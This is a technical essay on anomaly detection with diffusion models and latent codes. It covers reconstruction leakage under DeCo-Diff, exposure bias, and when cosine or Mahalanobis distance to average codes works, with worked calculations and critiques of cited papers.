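$$\frac{x_{k+1}}{\alpha_{k+1}} = \rho_k\,\frac{x_k}{\alpha_k} + (1-\rho_k)\,\hat z_k, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_k}.$$

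The weight $\rho_k$ lies between 0 and 1, because the noise falls at every step. The last move is to subtract $z_n$ from both sides and measure how much of the remainder lies along $d$, on a scale where the full anomaly counts as 1:

$$a_{k+1} = \rho_k\,a_k + (1-\rho_k)\,\ell_k .$$

Here $a_k$ is the anomaly's strength in the current state and $\ell_k$ is its strength in the denoiser's estimate. The anomaly's strength in the next state is a weighted average of the two. Even if the denoiser removes the anomaly completely ($\ell_k = 0$), a strength of $\rho_k a_k$ remains in the next state, because the sampler treats the removed anomaly as noise and adds part of it back.

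The retention $r_k = \ell_k/a_k$ is the share of the anomaly that the denoiser keeps at step $k$. Suppose there are two steps, the anomaly starts at full strength, the weight is 0.5 and the retention at the first step is 0.34. The state then carries

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.34 = 0.67 .$$

The reconstruction is the denoiser's estimate at the final step. If retention at that step is 0.45, the leak is $0.45 \times 0.67 \approx 0.30$, slightly less than the 0.34 from stopping after one step. If retention is 0.95, the leak is about 0.64. An extra step can therefore reduce or increase the leak. Zhang proves that if retention never exceeds its initial value, and that value is below 1, several steps always leak less than a single step, so a leak that grows with the number of steps must come from rising retention.

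With very many small steps, the recursion becomes a law of exponential decay:

$$a_{\text{end}} = a_{\text{start}}\,\exp\!\left(-\int_{\sigma_{\text{end}}}^{\sigma_{\text{start}}} \big(1 - r(\sigma)\big)\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma}\right).$$

When the noise ratio falls by a small percentage, the anomaly shrinks by that percentage times the share of the anomaly the denoiser removes. If the noise ratio falls tenfold, the anomaly keeps 79% of its strength at a constant retention of 0.9 and 22% at 0.34. Even at a retention of zero, the anomaly shrinks only as fast as the noise, so it becomes harder to see against the remaining noise only if the denoiser overcorrects and pushes the image past normal.

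### The leak in product photographs

Zhang measured the leak mainly in DeCo-Diff, a diffusion-based detector that works on codes from a frozen variational autoencoder. The images came from MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs in 15 categories. Measuring a leak requires knowing what the image would look like without the anomaly, so Zhang pasted 395 synthetic anomalies onto normal test images. For each of 1,220 real defects, which had no clean version, Zhang used the closest normal image that the model had not trained on.

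The table shows median leaks. The predictions use only the retentions measured during five-step runs.

| Steps | Synthetic, predicted | Synthetic, measured | Real, predicted | Real, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.411 | 0.653 | 0.642 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.535 | 0.751 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| 9 | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.805 | 0.803 |

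Only the rows for two, three and nine steps test the predictions, because the one-step leak is the first retention and the five-step runs supplied the data. The recursion is algebra and holds for any denoiser. The tests support the further claim that retention depends on the noise level and not on how many steps the sampler took to reach it. Predictions for other samplers, noise schedules and starting levels also came within 0.025, except when runs on clean codes started at much lower noise settings, where Zhang's method overestimated the leak by 0.03 to 0.09. The step-count predictions also held for three other diffusion models. But the law does not predict the retention, which has to be measured for each model. *GLAD*'s model, for example, leaked only 0.203 of the synthetic anomalies with one step and 0.227 with 25.

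The leak figure of 0.79 for real defects may be too high, because two wooden boards differ in their grain as well as in the scratch on one of them, and the model retains normal grain more strongly than it retains anomalies. If the figure is accurate, 21% of a defect's contrast remains in the difference image, so the squared error is only about 4% of what a complete repair would give.

Yet DeCo-Diff distinguishes defective products from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.992, so a large leak doesn't make detection impossible. A fifth of the defect is still enough to detect it if the defect has strong contrast and the model copies normal areas accurately enough. The leak matters most for faint defects and for finding the exact defective pixels.

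### Exposure bias

In the five-step runs on synthetic anomalies, retention rose from 0.338 at the first step to 0.445, 0.599, 0.783 and finally 0.954. Zhang attributes part of this rise, and most of the resulting growth in the leak, to exposure bias. This is a mismatch between training, where the denoiser's noisy inputs come from real images, and sampling, where every input after the first comes partly from the denoiser's own earlier estimates. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares this to a text generator that trains on correct sentences but has to continue its own output.

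*Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that even if a step begins from a correctly noised image, the error in the denoiser's estimate gives the next state a larger variance than the states used in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In 20-step sampling on CIFAR-10, the excess variance was largest near the end. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the growth to feedback: a biased state leads to a biased estimate, which makes the next state worse. Exposure bias may also explain why some image generators trained with 1,000 steps produce their best images with only 100 to 300.

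The anomaly is the part of the mismatch that harms detection. At low noise, the denoiser was trained on nearly clean normal images, but at test time it receives states that still contain much of the defect. DeCo-Diff has a mismatch from the first step, because it was trained on heavily corrupted codes but starts from the clean code of the test image.

To measure the contribution of exposure bias, Zhang also measured retention on the states that a perfect denoiser would have produced. Retention rose more slowly on these states, to 0.783 at the last step, and the recursion gives a leak of 0.390 instead of 0.583. Exposure bias therefore accounts for 0.193 of the leak, or 79% of its growth between one step and five. The rest of the growth occurs even on ideal states, because a denoiser changes its input less as the noise falls.

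### Why denoisers preserve unfamiliar content

At low noise, a denoiser trained only on normal images retains much of a scratch, even though it saw no scratches in training. Kadkhodaie et al. (2023) partly explain this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of face photographs. With 100 photographs or fewer in each set, each network memorized its own set. With 100,000, the two networks learned nearly the same function and generated nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise. A denoiser with enough data therefore learns a general procedure that hardly depends on which images it trained on.

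They found that this procedure resembles a classical method called shrinkage. The denoiser splits the noisy image into patterns, keeps the strong ones and suppresses the weak ones. For a pattern of strength $c$ in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal share to keep is

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

For a pattern of strength 1, the share that survives is 0.1 when the noise level $\sigma$ is 3, 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.99 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The patterns are ripples that follow the contours and smooth areas of each image. A scratch also consists of contours and smooth areas, so the same procedure would preserve it once the noise is weak.

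Networks seem biased towards these patterns even when the training data do not require them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on pictures of a single disk, which varied only in position, size and the brightness of disk and background. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep five patterns, one for each way the pictures can vary. The trained one also kept ripples along the disk's edge and in the background, and their number increased as the noise fell. The network therefore preserved kinds of variation that never occur in its training data, which is close to what must happen for an anomaly to survive reconstruction. The experiments did not include unfamiliar types of image, though, so extending the result to anomalies is an inference.

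Other work suggests that a denoiser needs little of the image when the noise is low. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that convolutional denoisers produce images far from their training data because they estimate each pixel mostly from its neighbourhood and treat every position alike. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) extends a similar patch-based account to transformers. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) uses this locality to train denoisers at low noise on images from outside the target distribution, which works when small crops from both sources look alike, even if the whole images do not. The same locality is a problem for anomaly detection, because such a denoiser has nothing to correct in an anomaly made of ordinary-looking crops.

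Javid and colleagues show that a denoiser trained on celebrity faces can produce plausible reconstructions of house numbers at several noise levels. But in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026), models trained on celebrity faces were worse at restoring damaged pictures of animals and of faces from a different collection. When a large part of a cat picture was missing, one method could fill the gap with a human face. The training data seem to matter most when the model must invent a large region, and much less when it only cleans up fine detail. This fits the dilemma over noise, because a detector needs the model to replace the anomaly but copy everything else.

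### Why normal detail fades too

The derivation of the survival law doesn't assume that $d$ is an anomaly, so the law also applies to normal detail. The grain of a particular wooden board, for example, shrinks at each step at a rate set by its own retention. In DeCo-Diff, the retention of normal detail rose from 0.839 to 0.991 over the five steps and was always higher than that of the synthetic anomalies. The detector works because of the gap between the two retentions, but changing the path usually raises or lowers both survival rates together.

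Zhang tested this with pixel average precision, which ranks pixels by anomaly score and averages the share of flagged pixels that are defective as the threshold falls. A perfect score is 100. DeCo-Diff scored 76.8 with five steps. With one step, less of the anomaly survived, but normal texture was also blurred. The score fell by 21.8 points on carpet and 22.0 on leather, whose textures are hard to reproduce, and rose by 3.1 on metal grids. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of steps for each category raised the score to only 77.4.

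In another experiment, the detector received the true outline of each defect and regenerated only that area from high noise. The average score rose by only 1.8 points, because regeneration also altered normal pixels near the defect. When the detector estimated the outlines itself, the best score was 72.7, lower than without regeneration, because the outlines missed the defects that had survived reconstruction.

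Retraining can change the retentions. Zhang fine-tuned DeCo-Diff on starting states like those it is given in use, with synthetic anomalies pasted in. This reduced the leak from 0.583 to 0.454, left the error on normal areas almost unchanged, and raised the score to 78.6. Training on the states that the sampler visits reduced the leak further but increased the error on normal areas, and the score was lower, at 77.8. Across six changes to the path and four to the training, no reconstruction scored above 78.7.

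Changing the comparison improved the results further. Zhang trained a small network, the comparator, on the input, its reconstruction and the difference between them. The comparator can raise a pixel's anomaly score without limit but can lower it only by a small fixed amount. Without this restriction, it learned to erase half-repaired defects, because the faint difference they leave looks like an error in normal texture, and it scored 75.2, below the 76.8 of the plain difference. With the restriction, it reached 79.2 on the original DeCo-Diff and 80.7 on the fine-tuned version, and added less than 2% to the computing time.

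The gain is mostly in outlining defects rather than detecting them. The whole-image AUROC stayed at 0.992. When Zhang left out normal pixels within 8 pixels of a defect, the comparator's improvement over the original model shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5. On VisA, another collection of product photographs, the full method raised pixel average precision from 57.5 to 60.0, but the fine-tuning contributed none of that gain.

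### Detection without a finished reconstruction

Some detectors avoid passing errors from step to step by not completing a reconstruction. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a method for finding brain injuries in newborns, adds fresh noise to the original scan at each noise level, so an error at one level cannot affect the next. It then compares two estimates, one that uses information about the patient's scan and one that relies only on what the model learned from healthy brains.

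Sakai and colleagues run the sampler in reverse. Their detector starts from features of the test image, takes three steps towards pure noise, and checks whether the result looks like a typical draw from a standard Gaussian. A model trained on normal images should map normal images to typical noise and anomalies to something less typical. The detector has no starting noise level to tune, and it processes about 88 images per second, compared with about one for most diffusion-based detectors.

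Broadly trained diffusion models may turn anomalies into approximately Gaussian noise, just as they do normal images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) found that models trained on ImageNet or celebrity faces did this to images from other collections, although traces of the original sometimes remained. They therefore measured the path to the noise instead of its endpoint. With the ImageNet model, the path's curvature separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.091 for the likelihood from a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The detector still needs normal data to learn the usual range of curvature, because an anomaly's path may curve either more or less than a normal image's.

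## When cosine distance to an average code has a meaning

Cosine distance compares the direction of an input's code with that of the average normal code. Ho and colleagues attributed the score's poor results on the gauge videos to the codes having no dominant direction, but they did not measure whether the codes had one.

The average of a set of codes almost always has a direction, even if the codes have nothing in common. Whether that direction is meaningful depends on how similar the codes' own directions are.

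### Measuring agreement

If $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are codes scaled to length one, the length of their average is the mean resultant length, $\bar R$. It is 1 if all the codes point the same way and 0 if the scaled codes sum to zero. For two codes at right angles, it is about 0.71.

Writing out the squared length shows what it measures:

$$\bar R^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_i \cdot u_j = \frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\bar c .$$

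Here $\bar c$ is the average cosine over all pairs of different codes. The term $1/N$ comes from pairing each code with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. If the codes are independent and share no direction, the expected value of $\bar c$ is zero, so the expected squared length of the average code is $1/N$. With 45 codes, $\bar R$ is then about 0.15. The direction of the average is due to chance, and another 45 codes would give a different one.

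A small sample therefore makes agreement look stronger than it is. Solving for $\bar c$ removes the bias:

$$\bar c = \frac{N\bar R^2 - 1}{N - 1}.$$

If 45 codes have an $\bar R$ of 0.15, their corrected average cosine is about zero. If $\bar R$ is 0.30, the corrected average cosine is 0.07, which corresponds to a mean resultant length of about 0.26 in the whole population of normal codes.

### Random vectors with many coordinates

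Two vectors with thousands of random coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes anomalies hard to detect from the codes of a variational autoencoder.

The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector with $k$ coordinates is the sum of $k$ squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $k$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2k}$. For 10,000 coordinates, the squared length is about 10,000 ± 141, and the length is about 100 ± 0.7. Nearly all such vectors therefore lie close to a sphere of radius 100. The probability density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume near it that a sample almost never lands there.

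The dot product of two independent vectors of this kind is a sum of 10,000 products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is 100. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 0.01, so about 95% of pairs are within 1.1 degrees of a right angle. In two dimensions, every angle is equally likely.

The same holds for any fixed direction. If it is the north pole, almost all random vectors lie near the equator. (The bound that Ascarate and colleagues print for this is too strong. For 10,000 coordinates it puts at least 99.9% of vectors within 0.02 of the equator on a sphere of radius 1, but the true share is about 95%. The bound is correct for a band twice as wide.)

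A variational autoencoder's training pushes codes towards this state, because the penalty pulls the cloud for each input towards a standard Gaussian. It also acts directly against a shared direction. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the encoder's means $\mu(x)$ over the training data. The average squared length of the means splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu(x)\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \mu(x)-\bar\mu\rVert^2 .$$

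The penalty includes half of each part. The second part is worth its penalty because it lets the decoder distinguish inputs. The first part doesn't improve reconstruction, because the encoder could subtract $\bar\mu$ from every code and the decoder could add it back through its bias terms without changing any output. A shared offset of length 10 would add 50 to the penalty for each input, so the best solution has $\bar\mu = 0$. Training a variational autoencoder on normal data alone therefore gives an average normal code close to zero, and its direction is mostly due to chance.

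Codes can be organized even when they share no common direction. In *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) trained a standard variational autoencoder with 128-number codes on handwritten digits. When they averaged each code down to three numbers and plotted the results, they saw a diffuse cloud. Yet a classifier that used only the nearest codes identified more than 90% of the digits. Codes of the same digit lay close together, although the whole set had no direction in common.

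The Cosmos tokenizer in the gauge detector has no such penalty, so this argument does not apply to its codes. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward and colleagues added one to the predictive model to pull the predicted codes towards mean 0 and spread 1. Ho and colleagues adapted that model for the gauges, but the training loss they report does not include the penalty.

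### A worked example with 45 codes

How strong must a shared direction be for cosine distance to work? The following is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose a normal code is

$$z = s\,e + \epsilon ,$$

where $e$ is a fixed direction of length one, $s$ is the length of the shared offset, and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise in $k = 10{,}000$ coordinates. Anomalies consist of noise alone. The detector averages $N = 45$ normal codes, the number of success videos in the gauge calibration set.

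1. The average is $m = s\,e + \bar\epsilon$. Averaging shrinks the noise but does not remove it, and $\bar\epsilon$ has a length of about $\sqrt{k/N} = 14.9$.
2. The offset and the remaining noise are nearly at right angles, so $m$ has a length of about $\sqrt{s^2 + k/N}$.
3. Project a new code onto the direction of $m$. Its noise contributes a standard deviation of 1, whichever way $m$ points.
4. For an anomaly, the projection averages zero. For a normal code, it averages $s$ times the cosine between $e$ and $m$, which is about $s/\sqrt{s^2 + k/N}$.
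5. The cosine is the projection divided by the code's length. All the codes have a length of about 100, so this division hardly changes their order.

The two groups therefore differ by

$$g = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + k/N}}$$

standard deviations of the score. With an offset of 1, this is $1/\sqrt{223.2} \approx 0.07$. With an offset of 10, it is $100/\sqrt{322.2} \approx 5.6$.

| Shared offset | Mean resultant length, all normal codes | Angle between computed and true direction | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC |
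|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 86° | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 79° | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 71° | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 56° | 5.6 | 1.00 |

The score fails when the shared direction is weak and estimated from few codes. High dimension alone does not cause the failure, since every row has 10,000 coordinates. Even a poorly defined average can be useful. At an offset of 10, the separation is almost perfect, although the offset is only a tenth of the length of the noise and the computed average is still 56 degrees away from the true direction.

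More calibration data helps up to a point. With an offset of 1, increasing the number of codes from 45 to 10,000 raises the gap from 0.07 to 0.7. The gap cannot exceed the offset, so even unlimited data would give a gap of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The codes also have to be independent. Frames from one video are so alike that hundreds of them may add little more than a single frame.

Extra coordinates can help. Suppose each coordinate has a shared offset of 0.1. With 100 coordinates, the total offset is 1 and the gap is 0.56. With 10,000 coordinates, the total offset is 10 and the gap is 5.6. Coordinates that add only noise have the opposite effect.

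The example makes detection easier by assuming that anomalies have none of the shared offset. An image of a gauge under glare still shows a gauge on a wall, so its code would probably keep some of that offset. If anomalies keep 80% of an offset of 10, the gap falls from 5.6 to 1.1 and the AUROC falls to about 0.78. Cosine distance to the average code therefore works well only when normal codes share a direction and anomalies depart from it.

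### Clusters that cancel

Codes can be highly organized and still have no useful average. Suppose the normal codes form two equal-sized clusters, offset by 100 in opposite directions. Two codes from the same cluster have a cosine of about 0.5, and two from different clusters have a cosine of about −0.5. The average cosine over all pairs is roughly zero.

With 45 calibration codes, one cluster has at least one more code than the other. If the split is 23 to 22, the average code points slightly toward the larger cluster. Codes in the larger cluster have a cosine distance of about 0.90 to the average, and codes in the smaller cluster about 1.10. Anomalies made of pure noise score about 1.00. The AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold at the 90% quantile of normal scores lies near 1.10, so the detector catches none of the anomalies.

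The centres of two unrelated clusters in a high-dimensional space are more likely to be at right angles than exactly opposite. The average then points partway towards both and remains usable. But subtracting the overall average from every code always makes the centres of two equally large clusters opposite. A variational autoencoder trained on both clusters does something similar, because its penalty drives the average to zero.

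### Offsets that every code shares

A shared direction can also be too strong. Most of the evidence for this comes from embeddings, codes that a model produces for purposes other than reconstruction, such as comparing texts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined three language models and found that word representations favoured some directions over others in every layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine between two random words was close to 1.

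Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of model. *The False Resonance* (2026) compared 1,000 random pairs of recordings from each of six speech datasets, using embeddings meant to capture emotion, and the cosines were consistently between 0.92 and 0.98. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), which maps research on transport, the median cosine between arbitrary pairs of papers was 0.833. Sometimes a few coordinates cause most of the effect. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), on measuring bias in word embeddings, cites earlier evidence that a handful of "rogue dimensions" dominate cosines in transformers.

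A large offset shared by all codes can make cosine distance a worse anomaly score because it changes what the score measures. The narrow range of cosines does no harm by itself, since a threshold can separate scores of 0.0050 and 0.0052 as well as 0.1 and 0.9. If every code in the worked example, normal or anomalous, had the same further offset of length 1,000 in some other direction, all cosines with the average would be about 0.995. At these small angles, cosine distance is nearly proportional to the squared straight-line distance from the average, so it includes the noise in all 10,000 coordinates instead of only the noise along one direction. Lacking the normal offset of 10 adds 100 to an anomaly's squared distance of about 10,200, but the standard deviation among normal codes is about 145. The gap therefore falls from 5.6 standard deviations to 0.7, and the AUROC falls from 1.00 to about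 0.69.

### What centring can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is centring, or subtracting an average code from every code before computing cosines. In the extended example, this would remove the offset of 1,000 and restore the gap of 5.6, provided the average contained the large offset but not the small one.

If an anomaly detector subtracts the average of the normal codes, the centred codes sum to zero and have no mean direction. The engineer would have to subtract the average of a broader collection of codes and then compute the mean direction of the centred normal codes. The studies of embeddings mostly avoid this problem because they compare codes with each other rather than with an average.

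An average cosine near zero after centring also does not prove that the codes are evenly spread. If $N$ codes have equal lengths and add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(N-1)$, whatever their arrangement. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured the average cosine between the centres of clusters of codes. Centring reduced it from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2, a vision model, and from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model. The paper calls this consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, but two opposite groups of centres would give nearly the same figure.

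*Beyond coauthorship* subtracted the mean, removed the direction in which the centred codes varied most, and rescaled each coordinate. The median cosine fell to −0.010. The paper calls removing that direction the decisive step, arguing that the direction encodes the mean of the collection. This is doubtful, because the mean had already been subtracted, and that step alone would probably have brought the typical cosine close to zero.

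*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) tests whether such corrections improve results. Most of the models it studies produce embeddings of length one, so the length of the average embedding is the mean resultant length. The paper computes this length from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, enough to make the chance contribution negligible, and compares several corrections on five models. The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points. Whitening rescales the centred codes so that they vary equally in every direction.

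| Model | Mean resultant length | Mean direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Removing the mean direction helped most where the resultant length was large, but even there the gains were below one percentage point. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, so the mean direction matters. Whitening made all five models worse, which suggests that some of the unevenness is useful. Across 38 models, the resultant length had a correlation of 0.72 with the statistical strength of the improvement on classification tasks. Ren and colleagues warn that they deliberately added models with large resultant lengths after seeing early results. None of the tasks was anomaly detection.

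*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) similarly proposes checking a model's geometry before trusting its cosines.

### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

Even if the codes share a clear direction, the cosines between them may be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this can happen with learned embeddings in models that predict from dot products, such as one that estimates a rating from the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If the first coordinate of every film is multiplied by 10 and the first coordinate of every user is divided by 10, all the predictions stay the same, but the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98.

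Autoencoders have the same freedom, since a linear encoder can apply any invertible matrix if the decoder applies its inverse. With bias terms, the encoder can also add any constant vector to every code if the decoder subtracts it. Adding a long enough vector would move all cosines close to 1 without changing any reconstruction. Nonlinear autoencoders also have this freedom if the encoder ends with a suitable linear layer and the decoder begins with one.

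Two tokenizers could therefore reconstruct every video identically but differ in which codes are far from the mean direction. In practice, the starting weights and the details of training determine which version results, and it may happen to work well, but the reconstruction loss does not favour it. A variational autoencoder's penalty does fix the origin, but at the average of the training codes, which is the worst place for this score when the training data are the normal data.

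Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but blames the training objective, not the cosine. If the objective keeps all embeddings at length one, rescaling individual coordinates is no longer allowed and the ambiguity disappears. Cosine distance then equals half the squared straight-line distance, since

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v$$

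for vectors of length one, and the two distances rank neighbours identically.

The disagreement comes mostly from considering different models. Bouhsine's defence applies to models whose training objective depends on directions, but not to the tokenizer in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, which has no loss on its codes. Scaling those codes to length one after training would not help, because scaling does not change the cosine between them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 both before and after scaling.

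### Did the gauge codes lack a direction?

Ho and colleagues' explanation could be right, but their results do not fit its simplest form. At the 90% quantile, a random direction should have caught only about 10% of the anomalies, but the success model's cosine score caught 45%. In the worked example, that rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations and an offset of about 4, so the separation is weak but present.

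This comparison is rough because only a video's highest score counts. An anomaly whose codes fluctuate more has more chances to cross the threshold, even if the direction is random.

High dimension does not seem to be the main cause either. If the gauge codes have the 16 channels of NVIDIA's continuous tokenizers, each has 32 × 18 × 16 = 9,216 numbers, close to the 10,000 in the example. In a rerun with frames of half the height and width, each code had a quarter as many numbers. At the 90% quantile, the success model's cosine score then detected 28 of the 53 anomalies instead of 24, and at the 95% quantile it detected 19 instead of 21. Both changes are too small to mean much.

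Published statistics suggest that Cosmos codes share an offset. Hugging Face's *AutoencoderKLCosmos*, the documentation for a software version of the tokenizer, lists the mean and standard deviation of each channel at each time step. (Despite the "KL" in the name, the tokenizer is not a variational autoencoder.) The means typically have a size of 0.11 at the first time step and about 0.05 at the last, and the standard deviations are typically 0.74 and 0.81. If the coordinates were independent, a code of 9,216 numbers would have a shared offset about 15 times the noise in one coordinate with the first step's statistics, and about 6 times with the last step's. In the worked example, either offset would separate normal codes from directionless ones fairly well.

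These figures are for a version that compresses each frame less than the one in the gauge experiment, and real coordinates are not independent, because neighbouring parts of an image resemble each other. More importantly, an offset found in codes of video in general would also appear in codes of gauges under glare, so it would give the detector a clear mean direction that does not help it detect anomalies.

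The gauge videos probably add another shared direction to the codes, because they come from only two sites and the camera centres on a gauge in every successful video. The tokenizer encodes each image patch at a corresponding position in the code, so similar layouts should produce similar codes. Much of this similarity would come from the wall, the pipes and the round dial, which also appear in most of the anomalous videos. The codes might also form two clusters, one for each site. The cosine score could fail because normal and anomalous codes share a direction, which is almost the reverse of the published explanation.

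The distribution of pairwise cosines would show which of these possibilities is right. Ascárate and colleagues recommend this measurement, which they call overlap, for diagnosing codes in general. A single narrow peak at 0 means the codes share no direction, a peak well above 0 means they share one, and several peaks suggest clusters. For the gauges, the calculation should use one code per video, because near-identical frames from the same video would inflate the cosines. It should also include pairs of one success and one anomaly.

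| Cosines between successes | Cosines between successes and anomalies | Likely reason for the poor score |
|---|---|---|
| One peak near 0 | Near 0 | No shared direction, as Ho and colleagues suggest |
| One peak well above 0 | About the same | A shared direction that anomalies also have |
| Peaks on both sides of 0, average near 0 | Any | Clusters that cancel |
| One peak well above 0 | Clearly lower | Not the direction; perhaps the use of each video's highest score |

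The 45 calibration videos would be enough for this check. They form 990 pairs, and with 10,000 independent coordinates the average cosine would have a standard error of only 0.0003, so even an offset of 3, which gives an average cosine of 0.0009, would probably be detectable. Correlated coordinates would make the estimate less precise, but a background strong enough to dominate the codes would still be obvious. Ho and colleagues have released their code and part of their data, so the check may not require recording new videos.

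## Scores that find a signal in the same codes

A score can miss an anomaly because the code contains no information about it or because the score doesn't measure that information. Accurate reconstruction is evidence that the information is there, since a decoder can reproduce glare on a gauge only if the code records the glare. So when reconstruction error misses an anomaly because the reconstruction is accurate, there is reason to look for a better score of the same code.

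In the gauge experiment, cosine distance and latent prediction error both used codes from the frozen Cosmos tokenizer, but latent prediction error identified more than twice as many anomalies.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the code of a gauge image has only two numbers, the contrast of the dial and the angle of the camera. In normal images, the contrast averages 10 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The angle averages 0 but varies more, with a standard deviation of 3, because the robot approaches gauges from many sides. An anomalous image has a contrast of 12 and an angle of 0.

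| Score | Normal code (10, 3) | Normal code (10.2, −3) | Anomaly (12, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to the average | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance to the average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The anomaly points in exactly the same direction as the average code, so its cosine distance is the lowest possible. Euclidean distance also fails to detect the change in contrast, because normal codes vary so much in angle that about half of them lie farther from the average than the anomaly does.

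Mahalanobis distance compares each departure from the average with the usual variation in that direction:

$$M(z)^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_j\cdot(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average normal code and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in a code vary and how they vary together. The $v_j$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of normal codes along $v_j$. Inverting $\Sigma$ turns each variance into a divisor, so a small departure adds a lot to the distance in a direction where normal codes vary little. The variance of the contrast is 0.04, which gives the anomaly a distance of $\sqrt{4/0.04} = 10$. If the normal codes are Gaussian, 90% of them have a distance below about 2.1.

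Mahalanobis distance also avoids a weakness of cosines, which is that an autoencoder can stretch or shift its codes without changing any reconstruction. If every code $z$ becomes $Az + b$, with $A$ an invertible matrix, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$ and the changes cancel:

$$\big(A(z-\mu)\big)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A(z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

An input therefore has the same Mahalanobis distance in every such version of the code.

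### Fewer codes than dimensions

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate from a limited number of normal codes. Once their average is subtracted, $n$ codes vary in at most $n-1$ directions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), on recognizing requests that a chatbot was not built to handle, gives this limit as one reason detection is poor with few examples. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) adds that even with more samples, the estimate is unstable unless they far outnumber the dimensions.

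If the gauge codes have 9,216 numbers, then 45 codes, one from each calibration video of a success, vary in only 44 directions. The estimated variance in the other 9,172 is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. An engineer can use a pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions, or add a small constant to every variance to make the matrix invertible. A calculation with standard Gaussian codes shows that either method can fail badly.

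With the pseudoinverse, every calibration code has the same squared distance, $(n-1)^2/n \approx 43$. A new normal code and an anomaly that differs only in the ignored directions both score about 0.2, so the detector flags neither. With a constant of 0.01 added, the calibration codes still score about 43, but a new normal code scores about 900,000, so the detector flags every new input, normal or not.

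The near-perfect Mahalanobis results for the gauge videos may have a similar cause, since they are what we would expect if the team scored the same videos it used to set the threshold. At the 95% quantile, the alarms also preceded the human observer by an average of 6.0 seconds for anomalies, and by 8.6 to 9.0 seconds for known failures and successes, in videos of about ten seconds. A detector that rejects almost anything unfamiliar would raise its alarms in the opening frames. Ho and colleagues warn that unstable inversion can make the score reject valid successes that only look different. They may have used many frames from each video, but near-identical frames would add few new directions.

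### Why a steadier estimate can hide the anomaly

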